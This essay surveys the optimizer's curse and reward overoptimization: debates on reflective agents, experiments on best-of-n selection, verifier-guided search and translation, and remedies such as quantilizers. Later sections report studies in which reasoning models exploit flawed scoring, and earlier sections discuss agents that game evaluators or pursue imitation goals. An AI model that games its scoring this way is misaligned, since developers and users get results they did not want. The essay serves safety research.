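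An agent with several values may also mislead itself. Turner gives the example of a person who wants a golden laptop. Because they want luxury, they think of the idea that buying one would stimulate the economy and so help people, which makes the purchase appeal to their altruism as well. Reflection can therefore favour a misleading plan through motivated reasoning. Turner expects motivated reasoning to disappear once an agent is clever enough to settle the conflicts between its values, but clever people are often good at finding reasons for what they already want.

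Turner supports his argument with examples from ordinary human thinking and offers no experiments. The examples make it plausible that a reflective agent avoids dangers it understands. They provide little evidence about dangers it hasn't learned to recognize, which an agent will meet more often when it searches for new kinds of plans.

### An agent that is satisfied with imitations

The pessimist's main objection concerns an agent that foresees everything correctly. Suppose imperfect training has produced an agent that equally values diamonds and "liemonds", the easily made imitations from the earlier example. It considers whether to spend its time simulating hostile minds, researching diamonds or researching liemonds. It rejects the first option for the reason Turner gives. It chooses to research liemonds because it can make far more of them.

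Like the counterfeiter in the first section, this agent hasn't fooled itself. Only the designers think anything has gone wrong.

Reflection may even lead such an agent to search harder. In the example with five candidates, the agent limits its search because it expects to regret an overrated plan. If the overrated plans produce liemonds, the agent expects no regret, so it has a reason to compare as many plans as it can.

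Byrnes made the objection more general. A programmer may want an agent to value diamonds, but the agent may end up with a different understanding of the word. It may then find a plan that it considers a clever new way to make diamonds but that the programmer would call a loophole. The agent uses its own understanding to judge whether a plan has fooled it. Byrnes thought that Turner's account seemed free of conflict only because it left the programmer out.

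Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied to simple evaluators that never change, and that a more complex one could survive many small faults. For example, it might compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and still work after losing a few. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added a note saying that he objects only to agents that mainly or only pursue the evaluator's output. The note answers Byrnes's complaint about evaluators, but it doesn't help an agent whose idea of a diamond includes liemonds.

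Turner answers that having different values from someone doesn't mean searching for errors. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks they will disagree about. He accepts that an agent that values only paperclips would make plans that are terrible for people, but he considers this a different problem from the optimizer's curse. The distinction is correct, but the liemond agent would still give its designers liemonds because liemonds are cheaper, even if it had no wish to disagree with them.

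The optimist replied more directly that an agent's idea of a diamond may be a provisional guess about something in the world. A person who learns about diamonds from a few examples can later discover that some stones are fakes, and will usually want the real ones. An agent might likewise investigate what the stones in its training were and settle on the right concept.

Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, described how an agent like this could reason. Suppose it is loyal to an ideal standard and regards its value function as an approximation to that standard. When it considers a plan to search widely and choose the highest-scoring option, it recognizes that some options score well on the approximation but badly on the standard, so it gives the plan to search widely a low score. It would also willingly replace its value function with a better approximation.

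An agent like Hebbar's could reject liemonds if its ideal standard were the designers' own. Training would then have to commit it to that standard and no other, which is the original problem again. Turner thinks a person's values are a large collection of learned influences on decisions, with no further standard behind them. That makes the reply harder for him to use, because an agent whose learned influences all favour liemonds has no standard by which to judge those influences wrong.

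### Whether values have to be perfect

Turner's main defence is that an agent's values can be flawed without causing disaster. A person who likes candy has many small habits related to it, such as reaching for candy when they see it, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating when they hear the word. If they lost the last habit, they would still like candy. Similarly, a pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both do well at school.

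An agent whose value fails badly in rare situations can avoid those situations if it foresees them. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this and isn't already in the house, he will stay away from it.

Shah agreed that losing one small habit would do little harm. He still worried that training could instil the wrong value. The mother might raise a child who values challenging tasks instead of hard work at school, and who enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Or a trainer might reward an agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts led to diamonds during training. The agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah argued that wrong values affect the choice of plans just as strongly as a faulty evaluator does, because the agent applies all of its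 intelligence to pursuing its values.

Turner and Shah have different faults in mind, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) offers a way to tell harmful faults from harmless ones. Under its definition, an agent's value function is catastrophic if optimizing it more and more strongly eventually leaves the expected value to people at or below some fixed low level. This must hold for every starting distribution over outcomes and every kind of optimizer, so a value function that lowers human value under some optimizers and raises it under others doesn't qualify.

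The size of an error in an agent's values is a poor guide to how good the outcome will be. Suppose people value every real diamond at 10 and every imitation at 0. One collector values pink diamonds at 10 but white diamonds and imitations at 0. Another values all real diamonds at 10 but imitations at 11. The first collector is wrong about white diamonds by 10 points, and the second is wrong about imitations by 11. But when each pursues its favourite option as hard as possible, the first produces pink diamonds, which people value at 10, and the second produces imitations, which they value at 0. Turner uses a similar pair of collectors, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white, to argue that imperfect values can still lead to diamonds.

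So the agent's values need not be perfect, but the option it ends up favouring most must be acceptable to people. This is a weaker requirement than scoring every option correctly. It is still hard to check, because that option may be one that neither the agent nor its trainers thought of during training.

### Whether an evaluation-seeking agent would doubt its evaluator

One of Turner's defenders argued that evaluation-seeking is self-defeating because part of the agent tries to trick another part, and thought that any agent would give it up after reflecting on it. Shah replied that an agent with no standard beyond its evaluator has no reason to think the evaluator is mistaken. He gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible course of action and maximizes an external reward. AIXI would gain nothing by its own standard from ignoring that reward. The defender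 conceded the point.

Shah argued that an agent that can reflect on its evaluator will try to avoid errors much as a value-driven agent does. Turner had described a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has acquired diamonds. Shah saw nothing incoherent in this wish. Bill might even be careful enough to study consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, so that he could be sure the person who enjoyed the belief afterwards would still be him.

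Value-driven agents can also be unsure what their values mean. Shah described an agent that has found a way to save energy in its diamond factories that leaves some impurities in the stones, and has to decide whether the stones still count as diamonds. Shah thought one could describe this agent, too, as searching for errors in its own values and having to defend against them. The defender expected the agent to be cautious because it wants diamonds. For example, it might look for savings that don't raise the question, or refuse any impurity until it could make sure it wouldn't keep lowering its standards.

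The defender then argued that to get diamonds from an evaluation-seeking agent, designers must make it want high evaluations and also build an evaluator it can't fool, while for a value-driven agent they only have to make it want diamonds. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

Shah agreed that the second list is shorter but doubted it is easier to complete. To make an agent want real diamonds, trainers must notice when it produces a picture of diamonds and withhold the reward. He thought that people who could judge an agent's plans well enough to do this could probably also build an evaluator the agent couldn't fool, particularly if the evaluator could see the reasoning behind each plan. He called this argument loose. By the end, the defender still considered value-driven agents more promising but agreed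 that this wasn't obvious, and Shah said they had mostly converged.

Shah's reply is strongest on training, because a trainer who can't tell good results from bad ones may give either kind of agent the wrong goal. The defender has the better case about what happens when training succeeds, because a value-driven agent that wants diamonds will help guard against its own mistakes, while an evaluation-seeking agent will keep looking for remaining weaknesses in its evaluator.

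### Which errors reflection can correct

Another participant in the discussion distinguished foresight from hindsight. An investor may expect a strategy to be safe and then lose a client's money, and someone may expect to like coffee and then find it disgusting. In both cases the person's own later judgement shows that the earlier one was wrong.

This distinction separates the errors that reflection can correct from those it can't. Write H(p) for the score that the agent's present value function would give to the actual outcome of plan p, if the agent saw that outcome accurately. With S, R and T as in the first section,

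S(p) − T(p) = [S(p) − H(p)] + [H(p) − R(p)] + [R(p) − T(p)]

The first bracket is a mistaken prediction, the second is the difference between what the agent values and what its training rewards, and the third is the misspecification of the reward. The first section counted the first two as estimation error because further reward can correct both, but reflection affects them differently.

Suppose an agent gives one point to each liemond, an object people consider worthless. The agent predicts that a plan will yield 90 liemonds, but it actually yields 70.

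| | Score in advance, S | Score of the actual outcome, H | Reward, R | True value, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers would spot the imitations | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Trainers would be fooled | 90 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In both cases the agent overrates the plan by 90 points, and thinking harder can remove at most 20 of them. A value-driven agent wants a high H, so it has a reason to find and correct those 20 points. An evaluation-seeking agent that wants a high S has the opposite incentive, and understanding its own predictions better would help it find plans that look better than they are.

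The other 70 points don't look like an error to the agent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies agents that refine their values by thinking about an option in more detail. It states a condition, the refinement reflection principle, that helps explain why the agent sees no error. Under this principle, an agent's current valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after considering the option more carefully. If the agent expected to value liemonds less after more thought, it would already have lowered their score.

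An agent that satisfies this principle can still have a reason to think more. Suppose it values two options at 50 each and expects further thought to change its valuation of the first to either 60 or 40, with equal probability. Its better option will then be worth either 60 or 50 to it, an average of 55. But it judges this gain by its own values, and an agent that is certain liemonds are as good as diamonds expects to learn nothing from reconsidering them.

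The correction therefore has to come from outside the agent, as it does for any misspecified reward. A trainer's objection to the liemonds will change the agent's aim only if further training alters its values or the agent already cares about what the trainer wanted. Shah thought agents that follow people's evaluations have an advantage here. When people don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, an evaluator can give the highest score to a plan that helps them find out, while an agent that simply values diamonds would have no reason to wait for the answer.

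## Experiments on systems that compare more candidates or search further

The debate about reflective agents relies on thought experiments about children and diamond-makers. The effect of simply comparing candidate plans is easier to test. Researchers have tested it mostly with language models, which can readily produce thousands of answers to one question.

### The Gao curve

Testing whether comparison helps requires knowing the true value of the answers a system chooses. Paying people to judge them all would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as an answer's true value. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 comparisons in which the gold model had labelled the better of two answers. A language model generated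 up to 60,000 answers to an instruction, and the system chose the one with the highest proxy score.

As the system compared more answers, the average gold score of its choice first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over a single answer, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, so d² is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

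For large n, d is close to the square root of log n. The benefit, αd, grows like the square root of log n, while the loss, βd², grows like log n and eventually exceeds it. The benefit minus the loss peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, d = α/β. An agent comparing n candidates would need about n⁴/20 candidates to double d. The table shows the curve for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

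| Candidates compared | d | Gain over a single candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

This agent does best with about 150 candidates, but it still does better with 60,000 than with one. An agent whose performance falls as it compares more candidates has compared too many, but it may still do better than if it had taken its first plan.

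If the errors were normally distributed and independent of true value, as in the earlier model with moderate errors, the gold score would keep rising, roughly in proportion to d. Something else must therefore cause the fall. Gao and colleagues expect that most of it comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score an answer highly for being long even when the extra length no longer improves it.

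Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down less. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Using a larger generator did not make it safer to compare many answers. A generator five times as large gave better ordinary answers and gained less from comparison, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the proxy overrated the chosen answers by almost the same amount. However, the researchers tried only two sizes, and both generators had learned from the same kind of human demonstrations.

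They also trained the generator on the proxy's score instead of using the score to choose among its answers. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following d(α − β log d). For the same proxy score, training changed the generator's behaviour far more than best-of-n did, yet it reached a higher peak gold score. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the risk of different methods.

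### What later experiments added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for trained generators also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The study measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one written by a person.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. The generator produced 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score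 each reached at any number of candidates.

With M comparisons, this peak gain closely followed

a + b√(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the gold model's labels contained no noise. (For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of its square root fitted about as well.) On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from roughly the first 10,000.

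Aouad and colleagues also proved two limits for a simplified model in which true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If an agent's choices have a divergence of K from its generator, its gain over a single candidate is at most

σ√(2K)

For best-of-100, the largest gain possible at this divergence is 2.69σ. An agent that scored candidates perfectly would gain 2.51σ from a hundred candidates, so best-of-n comes close to the limit.

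The other limit depends on the training data. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and only some of those are relevant to any one prompt. If the relevant share is r, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 log(1 + 2rM))

however many candidates the agent compares. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the divergence grow in step with log(rM). For best-of-n, that allows the number of candidates to grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The advice is hard to apply precisely, because r stands for how well the proxy generalizes from one prompt to another, and developers don't know it in advance.

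Comparing more candidates doesn't always cause a visible fall in accuracy. In the tail-competition experiments described earlier, overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, although it fell on some problems.

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used one reward model to check another. If the gold model and the proxies make some of the same mistakes, the results don't show them. Gao and colleagues also note that they did not study any gap between the gold model's labels and what people really want. In the terms of the first section, the gold score serves as both R and T, so the misspecification R − T is zero by construction. The curve measures the effect of estimating the right standard imperfectly. An agent trained on the wrong standard might have a much larger β, or errors that more comparisons from the same source would not reduce.

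### Checkers that only pass or fail

Some scores have only two values, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an arithmetic answer matches the answer key. An agent that uses such a score is a first-acceptable agent whose threshold never rises, so its accuracy levels off as it generates more candidates but doesn't fall.

The level depends on the share of candidates that are correct (c), the share of correct candidates that pass (the true-positive rate, t), and the share of incorrect candidates that pass (the false-positive rate, f).

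Suppose that c is 20 per cent, t is 90 per cent and f is 5 per cent. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct and 180 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong and 40 of those pass. So 180 of the 220 candidates that pass, or 82 per cent, are correct. This percentage is the checker's precision, and in general it equals

ct / [ct + (1 − c)f]

The precision is the limit of the accuracy in Iyengar's formula from the second section. The table shows this example for different numbers of candidates.

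| Candidates allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 30 | 82% | 18% | almost 0% |

An agent that gave its first answer without checking it would be right 20 per cent of the time and wrong 80 per cent, so the checker helps at every n above one. But the chance of a wrong answer still rises from 4 to 18 per cent as the agent keeps trying, which matters if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

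In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) proved that accuracy has an upper limit below 100 per cent if a checker passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. They also proved that accuracy still approaches 100 per cent, but more slowly, if the checker passes only some of the correct answers and no wrong ones. They conclude that rejecting correct answers only delays success, but that holds only when the checker never passes a wrong answer. In the example above, if t falls from 90 to 45 per cent while f stays at 5 per cent, the limit drops from 82 to 69 per cent. The limit depends on f divided by t, so a stricter checker raises it only if it cuts false positives by a larger proportion than true positives.

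Their figures for models that check reasoning one step at a time show why the ratio matters. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95 per cent of correct steps and 69 per cent of incorrect ones, while GenPRM-7B accepts 52 per cent of correct steps and 26 per cent of incorrect ones. If half of the proposed steps are correct, 58 per cent of the steps Qwen-PRM-7B accepts are correct, compared with 67 per cent for GenPRM-7B. A developer who compared only the share of correct steps accepted would choose Qwen-PRM-7B, the worse model for an agent that can keep generating candidates.

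Having several language models judge each answer by majority vote can also lower the limit, if voting increases false positives by a larger factor than true positives. Iyengar found this effect on one set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

### Programs that pass weak tests

The limit also matters in programming, where developers often let a model keep trying until its code passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. Both are standard collections of short programming tasks. The system accepted programs that passed the original tests, and the researchers measured true value with a much larger set of tests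 that the system didn't use.

Some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program still passed.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Even with unlimited tries, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's first program was more likely to be right than a program of theirs that had passed the tests.

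This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that stronger models' mistakes are more likely to pass the tests. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the comparison with GPT-4o depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. A stronger model can have a higher first share and a lower second one because it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 20 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 17 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the strong model's.

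Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that passed, and 0 to returning no program. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama comparison. At higher penalties, it was sometimes best to make no attempt. These results ignore the cost of running the models, so additional attempts lost value only because of the wrong programs that passed.

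This happens because the tasks differ in difficulty, even though the precision on any one task stays the same however often the model tries. Suppose the model is right on 90 per cent of attempts at an easy task and 1 per cent at a hard one, and the tests pass every correct program and 5 per cent of wrong ones. With one attempt at each task, about 6 per cent of the programs that pass are wrong, because nearly all of them are for the easy task. With unlimited attempts, the model eventually submits a passing program for each task, and on average 42 per cent of its submissions are wrong. The extra attempts go almost entirely to the hard task, where most of the programs that pass are wrong.

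An agent that keeps searching until a plan passes may face the same problem. It stops early when honest plans are easy to find and searches longest when they are scarce, so a plan that passes after a long search deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once. The strength of the effect varied, however. The share of wrong submissions rose steeply with more attempts for some models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and slowly for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

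### Translation and exact search

Best-of-n compares only the candidates it samples. Some systems instead build candidates piece by piece and use the score to guide the search. Machine translation is an unusually clear example because researchers found the highest-scoring of all possible outputs.

A neural translation system computes the probability of each next word, given the original sentence and the words so far. The score of a translation is the product of these probabilities, usually written as a sum of logarithms. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step, so it follows a single candidate. Beam search keeps several partial translations, adds possible next words to each, and keeps the highest-scoring results.

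*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a program for exact search, which always finds the translation with the highest score. Each extra word lowers the score, so the program can discard a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one found so far, without listing every way to finish it. Stahlberg and Byrne tested the search on translating 2,169 English sentences into German. They measured true value with BLEU, which reflects how much a translation's wording overlaps with one written by a person.

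| Search | Sentences where it missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Keeping ten candidate translations instead of one helped slightly. But for more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. The system had worked tolerably well because its search was too weak to find the translations with the most inflated scores.

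This happens because the system scores a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.6, the whole translation scores 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. The empty translation scores higher if the system gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping before the first word. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and exact search returned an empty translation for almost every sentence of more than 40 words or word fragments.

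Even a larger and better system gave its highest score to an empty translation for 26 per cent of sentences. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, shows quality peaking at a beam size of 10 and then declining as the translations become too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes empty outputs as a common result of removing the limits on the search, and extends exact search to a group of top-ranked translations.

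Banning empty translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to have at least a quarter as many words as the original, many were only slightly longer than that, because the scoring still favoured short outputs.

They then divided each score by the length of the translation, on about half of the sentences. Exact search reached a BLEU of 36.4, up from 27.2 with the original score. Beam search reached 36.3 with the adjusted score and 37.0 with the original. Correcting the known flaw therefore made exact search harmless, but it brought no benefit over ordinary beam search.

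An agent with a flawed value function could work well for years because its search is poor. If its developers then gave it a better search method, its results might collapse even though the value function hadn't changed.

### Mathematics and partial solutions

Newer systems use a similar search for mathematics. A language model proposes several first steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues from the best. The verifier therefore has to score solutions before they are finished.

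The effect of selection multiplies from step to step, as the pessimist argued about planning in stages. Taking the best of eight continuations at each of ten steps can make a particular solution up to 8^10 (about a billion) times as likely. A verifier's mistake at an early step also affects all the later steps that build on that one.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this kind of search on school and competition math problems. Two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, generated the solutions. One type of verifier estimated how likely a partial solution was to end in the right answer, and the other judged whether its steps were correct. The system kept between 1 and 32 partial solutions at a time and generated eight times as many at each step. The researchers compared this search with generating the same number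 of complete solutions without a verifier.

They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution had the correct answer. For DeepSeekMath on competition problems, the table shows how many percentage points better or worse guided search did than unguided sampling.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
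|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search was better throughout with one finished solution, so scoring eight possible steps and keeping the best improved on taking whatever step came first. It was worse throughout with 32 finished solutions, and the gap was widest on hard problems and on kinds of problem missing from the training, which is where people would most like a search to help.

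The researchers traced most of the failures to the verifier. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches with the outcome verifier, the generator had produced partial solutions that could have led to the right answer, but the system discarded all of them at some step.

These figures don't show that 32 guided solutions are worse than a single unguided one. Unguided sampling gains a lot from 32 independent attempts, while guided solutions often start from the same few early steps and so fail together. The measure also counts a batch as successful if any solution in it is correct. A real system would still have to pick one, and unguided sampling doesn't help with that.

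A second test examined more directly whether comparing more candidates helps. The researchers kept the number of surviving partial solutions at eight and increased the number of candidates from which those eight were chosen. On the competition problems, this didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The extra candidates included more usable steps, but the verifier often ranked none of those steps among the top eight.

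### How far answers resemble plans

The same mathematics describes selecting an answer and selecting a plan. The translation and mathematics systems also build their candidates in stages, as a person does when planning.

But the systems in these experiments score complete answers, whereas an agent has to predict a plan's results before scoring it. The experiments leave out the world model and its mistakes, so an agent's scores may well be less accurate than the scores in these experiments.

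Bad answers also do limited damage in these studies. BLEU can't fall below zero, and most of the studies count every wrong solution as an equal failure, so L, the second section's term for the loss from an overrated candidate, is small. Comparing five or ten candidates can easily be worthwhile under those conditions but a mistake for an agent whose worst plan would ruin a company. The programming study is the main exception. Stroebl and colleagues varied the penalty for a bad result and found that the best number of attempts dropped as the penalty rose.

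The robot-action experiments in the fourth section are closer to planning in both respects, since the robot must continue from the result of its choice. But even there, the agent usually picks one short movement at a time.

### Reasoning models and flawed scoring

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. When they use tools to carry out a task, they can consider different courses of action along the way. They therefore seem well suited to testing whether an agent that thinks more is more likely to choose a plan that scores well for the wrong reasons.

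Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight kinds of task with flawed scoring, from programming to customer service. They measured how often models took high-scoring actions that the developers or users didn't want.

They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model took such actions more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. Three of the four earlier models answered without extended reasoning. The fourth had already learned to imitate reasoning, and its pair showed the smallest increase. On average, the rate quadrupled on programming tasks and rose by 43 per cent on the other tasks.

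*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models that share the same initial training. On tasks that required a series of tool operations, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited the scoring on the same tasks, so a capable model doesn't have to do so.

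These comparisons don't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because the training also changed what the models tend to do. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded similar shortcuts on programming tasks. The later models would then think of those shortcuts sooner and choose them without comparing alternatives. Thaman notes that the two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. In the other study, some of the earlier models also struggled to get far enough into the harder tasks to exploit anything.

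*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by training models with and without written reasoning on the same deliberately exploitable reward. The models that reasoned learned to exploit it sooner, but both kinds ended up near the maximum reward. Reasoning seems to have helped the models find the flaw sooner without much changing the end result.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much each of six models reasoned. All six exploited the scoring more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one task on which more reasoning reduced the rate of exploitation. The two Claude models exploited the scoring at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting.

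The Claude models may sometimes be inclined at first to take the high-scoring option, then decide against it when they have room to reconsider. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that more reasoning only means comparing more plans by the same flawed score, in which case the rate should have been lowest with no reasoning. It also resembles Turner's picture of an agent that reflects on where its plans would lead, although the experiment can't show what the models were doing internally.

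A model may reason at length without comparing plans. It can spend thousands of words working out the details of its first idea, checking arithmetic or recovering from an error. In Thaman's tests, the written reasoning included an explicit justification in 72 per cent of the episodes in which a model exploited the scoring. But a justification for one plan doesn't show how many others the model considered, or whether it chose by score. Extra reasoning also makes a model better at carrying out difficult plans, so it can raise the rate of exploitation even if the model's choice of plan stays the same.

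## Ways of comparing plans that reduce the harm from a flawed score

Most of the agents in the experiments acted on the candidate with the highest score. An agent with the same generator and flawed value function can do better by adjusting the scores, choosing among its candidates in another way, or getting a second opinion. All of these remedies require information beyond the score.

### Shrinking the scores

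Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, also proposed a remedy for it. The agent starts with a prior, which is its estimate of how good plans tend to be before it has scored any of them. It then treats each score as imperfect evidence and works out what the plan is probably worth. Suppose true values are normal with mean m and variance σ_T², and errors are normal and independent with mean 0 and variance σ_E². The corrected score is

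m + [σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)] × (S − m)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. The noisier the scores, the closer the agent moves each one to the prior mean.

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. In the earlier model with moderate errors, the highest-scoring of ten candidates had an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With a prior mean of 0, the agent halves the score, so its estimate matches the true value on average.

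Halving every score to correct for error doesn't change which candidate plan the agent picks, because the plans stay in the same order. The correction changes the choice only if the agent trusts some scores more than others. For example, suppose the agent is offered a certain 1.5 in place of its best candidate, which scores 2.18. Without the correction it would refuse, but with the correction it would accept, because the candidate's score falls to 1.09. Or suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a novel plan scores 3 with an error variance of 4. If true values have variance 1, the corrected scores are 1.6 and 0.6, so the agent picks the familiar plan.

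If the prior and the error variances are right, considering another candidate never lowers the average result, because the agent switches only when the new plan is probably worth more.

Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker object that the prior and the variances are estimates too. If they contain a large mistake, a search through many plans will tend to find it. Suppose one plan in a hundred is unusual, with scoring errors that have a standard deviation of 10, while the agent assumes a standard deviation of 1 for every plan. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten are unusual, and the best of those scores about 15.5. The agent corrects this to 7.7, but such a plan is worth about 0.15 on average. If the agent had known the right variance, it would have chosen an ordinary plan worth about 2.3.

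The correction also doesn't help against a flaw that the prior leaves out. If the badly overrated 1 per cent of plans in the example all score 10, the correction halves their scores to 5, which is still higher than the score of any plan the agent is likely to think of that isn't badly overrated. An agent that knew a score of 10 meant a plan was badly overrated would avoid those plans, but then its designers would have known about the flaw and could have fixed the value function.

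### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different choice rule in a 2016 paper. Her agent, the quantilizer, ranks plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

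The plans come from a base distribution, such as what people do in the same situation. When q is 1, the agent imitates that distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring plan available. A first-acceptable agent is also a quantilizer if a fixed share of the generator's plans clears its bar.

Taylor's main result limits the harm such an agent can do. Write D(p) for the probability of plan p under the base distribution, and Q(p) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards the lower-scoring plans and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1. Therefore Q(p) is at most D(p)/q. Now let C(p) be any harm that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Adding up over all plans gives

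Σ Q(p) C(p) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(p) C(p)

The expected harm from a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm consists of. For example, if the base distribution is how people trade shares, a 0.1-quantilizer does on average at most ten times as much unscored damage as those people do.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it makes any plan at most n times as likely to be chosen as a single random draw would. A quantilizer gets more benefit for the same limit. If scores are accurate and normally distributed, a random plan from the top tenth is on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

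To build an approximate quantilizer, developers can generate 100 candidates and pick at random among the ten with the highest scores. In the 1 per cent example, one of the hundred is overrated on average, so the agent acts on an overrated plan 10 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for best-of-100. If an overrated plan causes a loss of 10, the quantilizer averages about 0.6 and the best-of-100 agent averages −5.42. If the loss is 100, however, the quantilizer averages about −8.4, much worse than the −1.0 averaged by an agent that takes its first plan, because the quantilizer acts on overrated plans ten times as often.

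*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems and works out when they stop applying. If the designers know only that the base distribution's average harm is limited, no other choice rule offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. But the guarantee weakens if plans can have benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose people's plans do 1 unit of unscored harm on average. With no hidden benefits, a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 10 units. If a plan can have hidden benefits of up to 5 units, the quantilizer can lose as much as 55, because the benefits of most plans could offset far greater harm from a few in the average. If the hidden benefits have no limit, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

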